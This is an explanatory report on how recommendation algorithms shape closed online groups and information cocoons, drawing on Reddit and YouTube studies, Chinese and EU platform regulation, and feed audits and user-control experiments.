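Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking also changes what people post. They learn which posts spread and write more like them, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. This could explain why experiments on a few thousand feeds find small effects on individual readers even if ranking has large effects over time. Changing so few feeds gives people little reason to write differently.

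Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure how much authors adapt. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) similarly argues that a new recommender can look worse than it is in a limited rollout, because too few people use it for creators to adapt, posts to go viral or enough data to build up. In Ruth's case, campaigners might write more for outsiders if a full rollout gave them an outside audience. They might also write angrier posts if anger attracted more replies.

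### When one community meets another

Reddit is useful for studying contact between groups because its users gather in separate communities called subreddits. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) examined 137,113 posts from 2014 to 2017 that linked to a post in another community. About 22,000 of these links sent an unusual number of people to comment in the linked community. In 1,809 cases, the linking post was hostile. For example, one post in r/conspiracy invited members to look at the "brainwashed idiots" in r/Documentaries.

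Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of these conflicts, usually with communities that discussed similar subjects from a different point of view. Moderators removed about 20% of comments in the targeted discussions, compared with under 1% in similar discussions. Over the following month, the attackers became more active in the community they had attacked, and its own members became less active. After neutral links, visitors also became more active in the linked community, but its existing members did not become less active.

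Hostility therefore seems to matter more than contact. Recommending the engineer's post to Ruth is more like a neutral link than a hostile one, unless a fellow campaigner reposts it with an insult. The comparison is imperfect because Reddit users chose to create and follow these links. The software that classified the links as hostile or neutral was also right only about 80% of the time, so some were probably misclassified.

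Members of the targeted communities were more likely to stay active when they replied directly to the attackers, often angrily. The replies may not have caused this, since people who feel more attached to a community may be more willing to argue and more likely to stay.

In *Stranger Danger!*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) later studied whether contact with a group's members draws outsiders into it. Reddit users who received a reply from a member of one of three fringe communities, including r/The_Donald, while posting elsewhere on the site were up to 4.2 percentage points more likely to join that community within eight weeks than similar users who received no such reply. Toxic replies raised the chance by a further 5 points on average. Replies from members of three ordinary communities, including r/climatechange, had little or no effect.

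This suggests that opening a closed group could help it recruit, at least if the group is extreme. But Russo and colleagues counted anyone who posted or commented once as having joined, so someone who went there to argue would count too. They matched people on their past activity and on what they had written, but couldn't rule out hidden differences, such as an existing interest in the group.

Sudden inflows of newcomers have done less damage than many expected. The fear goes back to the 1990s, when America Online connected its customers to the discussion network Usenet and longtime users complained of an "Eternal September" of newcomers who ignored local customs. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) studied a similar surge in r/NoSleep, a horror-story community with strict rules about staying in character. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) recounts that this growth caused no major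 disruption, and that other communities also kept their quality after surges. Small communities were more vulnerable than large ones.

The inflow most like a recommender change happened when Reddit added several communities to the default feed shown to new users. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) cites a 2017 study of a handful of these communities, which found no significant change in their language despite the inflow. Other research it reviews finds that newcomers adopt a community's way of writing within their first few comments and tend to match its level of toxicity.

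These findings are reassuring for a large, civil community that receives some of Ruth's fellow campaigners, but less reassuring about outsiders who join the campaigners, because newcomers to a hostile group may become more hostile. Stable language also doesn't show that existing members stayed or were happy with the change.

### Effects on other platforms

A change to one platform's recommendations can affect what people share elsewhere. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat, but would leave them on the site. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) notes that YouTube's own estimate of the reduction had reached 70% by that December.

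*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared sharing on Twitter and Reddit before and after the announcement. Sharing of videos that a classifier had labelled as conspiracy content declined by about 0.7% a day on both sites. Sharing of videos from a set of politically extreme channels declined by about 0.3% a day.

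However, sharing of all videos from conspiracy-oriented channels rose by about 16% on Reddit and did not change significantly on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues suggest that these channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend. YouTube may also have filled the gaps in people's recommendations with milder videos from the same channels. A diversity intervention could have a similar result if a platform removed some campaign posts from Ruth's feed and the recommender replaced them with slightly milder ones.

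The study can't prove that YouTube caused these changes, because it has no comparison group unaffected by the announcement. Sharing of mainstream news videos increased over the same period, so a general loss of interest in YouTube is an unlikely explanation. But YouTube did not publish a list of the videos it had stopped recommending, and other events could have affected interest in conspiracy theories.

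A later experiment with TikTok users shows why effects on other platforms may depend on how many people are treated. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* found that the value people placed on other social apps rose more if everyone lost access to TikTok than if they alone lost it, because these apps are more useful when other people use them too. Similarly, a few scattered campaigners in a test might tolerate more varied posts to stay with their friends, but if a platform changed the feeds of Ruth's whole group, they could all move to another platform together.

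## Deployed tools, audits and legal requirements

Several large platforms give people tools to widen their feeds. Platforms in China do so under government pressure, while EU law gives users a different kind of choice. Neither Chinese nor EU rules specifically require platforms to measure how diversifying one group's feed affects other groups.

### China's campaign against information cocoons

On 12 November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and three other government bodies began a three-month campaign on platform algorithms. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), the targets included homogenised recommendations that create information cocoons, along with manipulated trending lists and price discrimination against loyal customers. tech360.tv's *Chinese Authorities Take Action to Regulate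 Online Platform Algorithms* reports that the official notice bans pushing highly homogenised content that fosters addiction.

The lawyer Cai Ming sets out a more detailed checklist issued for the campaign in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide for companies. Under the checklist, platforms should have measures against cocoons and homogenised recommendations, and should diversify what they push, for example by removing duplicates and dispersing similar content. They should also track the results and cooperate with inspectors.

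Dispersal means spacing similar items apart. Ruth wouldn't get five turbine videos in a row, but she could still get all five in one evening. According to Cai, the checklist sets no minimum level of diversity and doesn't distinguish topics from viewpoints, so a platform could comply by adding football and cookery to Ruth's feed.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), only encouraged platforms to remove duplicates and disperse content. The checklist made these measures an expectation. The rules already required a convenient way to turn recommendations off, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* describes as a world first. The checklist adds that platforms may not keep prompting people to turn them back on.

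Users must also be able to skip choosing interest tags, see and manage the tags used for their feed, and mark content as "not interested", after which the platform should show them less content like it. That last requirement can conflict with the demand for diversity if people like Ruth use it on outsiders' posts.

### What the platforms built

By May 2025, Douyin let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping platform, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button meant to show people content outside their usual range in one click. In *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, Dou (2025) reports that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also changed features. But an official at the regulator said that some features were ineffective, that recommended content was often of low quality, and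 that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

Platforms have had their own reasons to add variety. TikTok said in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that it mixed different kinds of content into feeds to interrupt repetitive patterns. One of its concerns was distress, for example when someone who has just ended a relationship keeps seeing videos about breakups. Limiting repetition on such subjects doesn't require showing anyone an opposing view. However, Caixin Global's *The growing challenges of internet platforms spur calls for reform and balance* (2025) notes that platforms' basic business models may favour homogeneous content, which would give them a commercial reason to add little variety.

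On 8 January 2025, Douyin's vice president Li Liang rejected the idea that the company's algorithms contribute to filter bubbles. In March the company published an explanation of how they work, which TechNode described. One model converts each user and each video into numbers and recommends the videos whose numbers are closest to the user's. This is the similarity matching that narrows content in Piao's model. Another model has a part that learns links to rare or unfamiliar features, which could widen a feed. The published design could therefore narrow or widen feeds, and only measurements of what people are shown could determine which it does.

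The tools have spread since then. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a November review in the regulator's magazine, credits official guidance for features called "cocoon assessment" and "one-click cocoon-breaking", and for better systems for dispersing content and supplying varied information. It gives no data on how many people use these features or whether their feeds changed.

The new rules and enforcement of 2026 have mostly concerned other problems. In January, regulators issued a list of prohibited algorithm practices for services such as food delivery, and pressed companies to make 63 changes, including to how they assign orders and calculate commissions. In September, they published draft rules to protect minors. *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026), a report by 财新网 (Caixin), describes these rules as limiting algorithms that induce compulsive use. A broader revision of the rules for internet services, republished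 by 泉州网 as *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), was open for comment until 2 August. Its general principles include guidance by "core socialist values".

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommenders, at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks. The risks include harm to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, including media pluralism.

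This duty doesn't require platforms to diversify recommendations. A platform that concluded closed groups were damaging civic discourse could show their members more outside posts, or it could rank hostile posts lower, which the field experiments support better. But the duty covers harm to society as well as to the individual user, so it allows for the question that China's checklist omits. If a platform sent Ruth's group to the engineer's posts and set off a wave of abuse, it would have created a risk to assess.

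Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. It doesn't require diversity either. A platform might offer everyone the same popular posts, or a newest-first feed of the accounts they follow. The newest-first feed can leave members of a closed group with even fewer outside posts. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also suggests that switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier influence on whom people follow.

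Recent cases have tested these duties but have not required platforms to diversify recommendations. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the default feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender, including its switch to a Grok-based system. In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommender and features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The concern there was compulsive use, which a more varied feed might increase if it held people's attention better.

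### Whether live feeds are narrow

Some users describe feeds that are hard to leave. A university teacher told China's state broadcaster that everything recommended ended up being of the same type (央视网, *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”*). Audits can check whether such experiences are common.

The largest of these studies, *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* by Li, Gao and colleagues, followed 569,975 people who joined Kuaishou on 1 January 2021 for the rest of that year. It used the platform's 820 categories, which range from broad ones such as animals to narrow ones such as pandas, and counted a video as watched if the user got at least halfway through it. Variety rose for about two months and then generally fell, although the entropy of the most active users' feeds stayed stable. People also watched a narrower mix than the recommender showed them.

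The rise and fall may partly reflect how much people watched, because the researchers measured variety weekly. If new users watched more for two months and then lost interest, the number of categories would rise and fall even if the recommender never changed.

The study gives Douyin's denial some indirect support. Users for whom the recommender was more accurate, meaning they watched more of what it showed them, had only very slightly less variety (a correlation of −0.05). People who followed a wider range of creators watched a somewhat wider range of videos (0.17). Age, gender, type of city and phone price together explained only about 1% of the differences between users. But these are correlations, and users for whom the recommender was more accurate may differ from others in ways that hide an effect of accuracy on variety. Three of the eight researchers worked at Kuaishou, and the data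 predate both the 2022 rules and the campaign.

More recently, *PersonaAct* used software agents to examine feeds. The researchers recorded two people watching a total of 1,719 videos, interviewed each person with an automated system, and trained an agent to imitate each one. The agents then used new Bilibili accounts. After 800 videos, the number of categories in a moving window of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. The fixed window improves on weekly counts because watching more videos can't raise the score.

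However, some narrowing is normal on a new account. A recommender that has no data on a user has to try many subjects, so its range will shrink as it collects data, even if it settles on a reasonably broad mix. The agents also imitated users imperfectly. Their predictions of how long the second user would watch a video were off by 19.1 seconds on average, although half of that user's views lasted 7.3 seconds or less. A general-purpose language model without the training had the same average error, but the trained agent did better on another error measure, which takes account of how long each view lasted.

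To test whether a feed could be escaped, the researchers reversed each agent's behaviour after 400 videos. Videos it would have watched for a long time now got a short view, and the other way round. After 400 more, they compared the categories in the two halves on a scale where 0 means an identical mix and 1 means no overlap:

| Platform | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
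| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The second agent's Douyin feed changed least, which is some evidence that the feed is hard to redirect, but it comes from only one imitated user. Feeds also change as new videos appear, and there was no comparison run in which the agent kept its old habits, so part of each score could be ordinary change.

A high score doesn't mean a broader feed either. When the first agent reversed its behaviour on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of its videos to 6.3%, and music and animation took much of the space. The ten largest categories made up about 51% of the feed both before and after, so the change had mostly replaced one set of interests with another of similar breadth.

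The agents could only watch, like, comment and share, so the audit didn't test the "cocoon-breaking" buttons. An easy extension would be to give two copies of the same agent identical accounts and have one press the button. The difference in their feeds a week later would show whether the tool had a lasting effect.

### Giving news readers more control

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested a more direct kind of control. In late 2021 they recruited 102 US voters to use a political news recommender. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down. Half also had sliders that showed the interests and political stance the system had inferred for them on eleven topics, and they could use the sliders to change those inferences.

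The recommender scored each article by

$$s = 0.4\,s_r + 0.6 \times \frac{\text{match on topic} + \text{match on stance}}{2}$$

where $s_r$ is the predicted chance of an up-vote based on the article's text. Moving a slider changed the second part, which carried more weight than the prediction from past votes. Each article had a stance from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), and its extremeness was the distance from zero. The average extremeness of the top 200 recommendations changed as follows:

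| Starting feed | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |

People with sliders moved further in both directions. Those who started with partisan feeds generally moved towards the centre, while those who started nearest the centre moved outwards on average. Each third contained only 34 people, and none of the three differences between the groups meets the stricter significance threshold that Liu and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses per measure.

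Political diversity, measured as entropy from 0 to 1, fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, if half of someone's articles are very liberal and half very conservative, extremeness is 2 and diversity is 0.43. If the system replaces them all with neutral articles, both scores drop to 0.

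The slider showed the same value for these two feeds because it displayed the average stance, which is zero in both. Users who wanted to read strong arguments from both sides could not request them directly. A control meant to open a closed feed would need a setting for the range of views as well as one for the average.

The sliders did make people more aware of how narrow their recommendations were. Qu and Xu (2026), in *解构“信息茧房”*, likewise found that Chinese users who perceived algorithms as more transparent tended to have weaker information cocoons, partly because they looked for information more actively. But the study measured perceived transparency, and people who already look things up may simply know more about how their feeds work.

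### User choice or platform-set diversity

The argument for leaving diversity to users starts from autonomy. Ruth chose to follow her fellow campaigners. If the platform fills part of her feed with posts she hasn't asked for, it replaces her judgement about what is worth reading with its own. Respecting users' choices also means accepting that some will use controls to narrow their feeds, as some participants did with the sliders.

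Few people may use the controls, which would limit the effect of this approach. In a newspaper commentary, *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (2026) report that Chinese platforms place their cocoon-breaking tools deep in the settings menu, and that very few people use them. They also found that a feed soon narrows again unless the user responds enthusiastically to the new material. They give no usage figures, but if only a small share of a closed group used the tools, most members' feeds would stay the same. Suppose five of the 100 closed-group members on the invented platform used a button that gave them three more outside posts a day. The group's average would rise by 0.15 posts, whereas it would rise by three if the platform added the same three posts to everyone's feed. The five would probably also be among the most curious members.

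The slider experiment avoided this problem by sending people to the controls after every five articles they rated, and whenever they downvoted three in a row. A platform could do the same without deciding what anyone should see. Wang and Zhang want regulators to require that platforms display the controls prominently and remind users about them regularly. This seems a sensible first step, since more people would use the controls and the choice would remain theirs.

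Autonomy is also an incomplete defence, because Ruth's choice affects other people. If she opens her feed, the engineer, who never opted in, may get angry replies. Outsiders need some control of their own, such as limits on who can reply when the platform starts showing their posts to a new audience.

Anyone other than the user who sets the mix also has to decide what counts as good variety. Katherine Li (2024) reports in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* that China's campaign was meant to promote "healthy content" as well as prevent cocoons. Yang Dong (2026), in *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, acknowledges that cocoons still occur and calls for recommendations that favour "positive energy" and high-quality work. Wang and Zhang suggest a whitelist of authoritative science sources that would get extra weight at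 the start. They also propose a "viewpoint balancer" that would follow an article on a disputed scientific question with good articles from other angles.

The whitelist and the balancer would have different effects. Showing everyone more posts from the same approved institutions could widen each person's range of topics while making different people's feeds more alike, a distinction Anwar and colleagues drew. If the approved institutions all supported the wind farm, Ruth's feed would contain both sides, but her neighbours' feeds might lose the opposing one. The balancer is closer to viewpoint diversity, though someone still has to choose which angles to include.

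Deciding which groups are closed is just as contentious. A support group for people with a rare illness, or a community that speaks a minority language, could look as closed as Ruth's campaign by any measure based on links. Its members may have good reasons to keep to themselves, and sending in outsiders could harm them. If a platform exempted the groups it considered harmless, it would be judging their purposes, and a government could press it to diversify recommendations only for the government's critics. Publishing the measure and the threshold in advance, and letting groups contest the result, would make such abuse easier to spot. It would not settle where the threshold should be, and the size of the target group depended heavily on the threshold in Vendeville's data.

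A platform could avoid labelling groups by giving everyone slightly more varied recommendations by default and letting them switch this off. This would reach people who never open the settings, and it would respect choice better than a compulsory mix. But it would lose the main advantage of targeting, which is a much smaller change to the feeds of people outside the closed communities.
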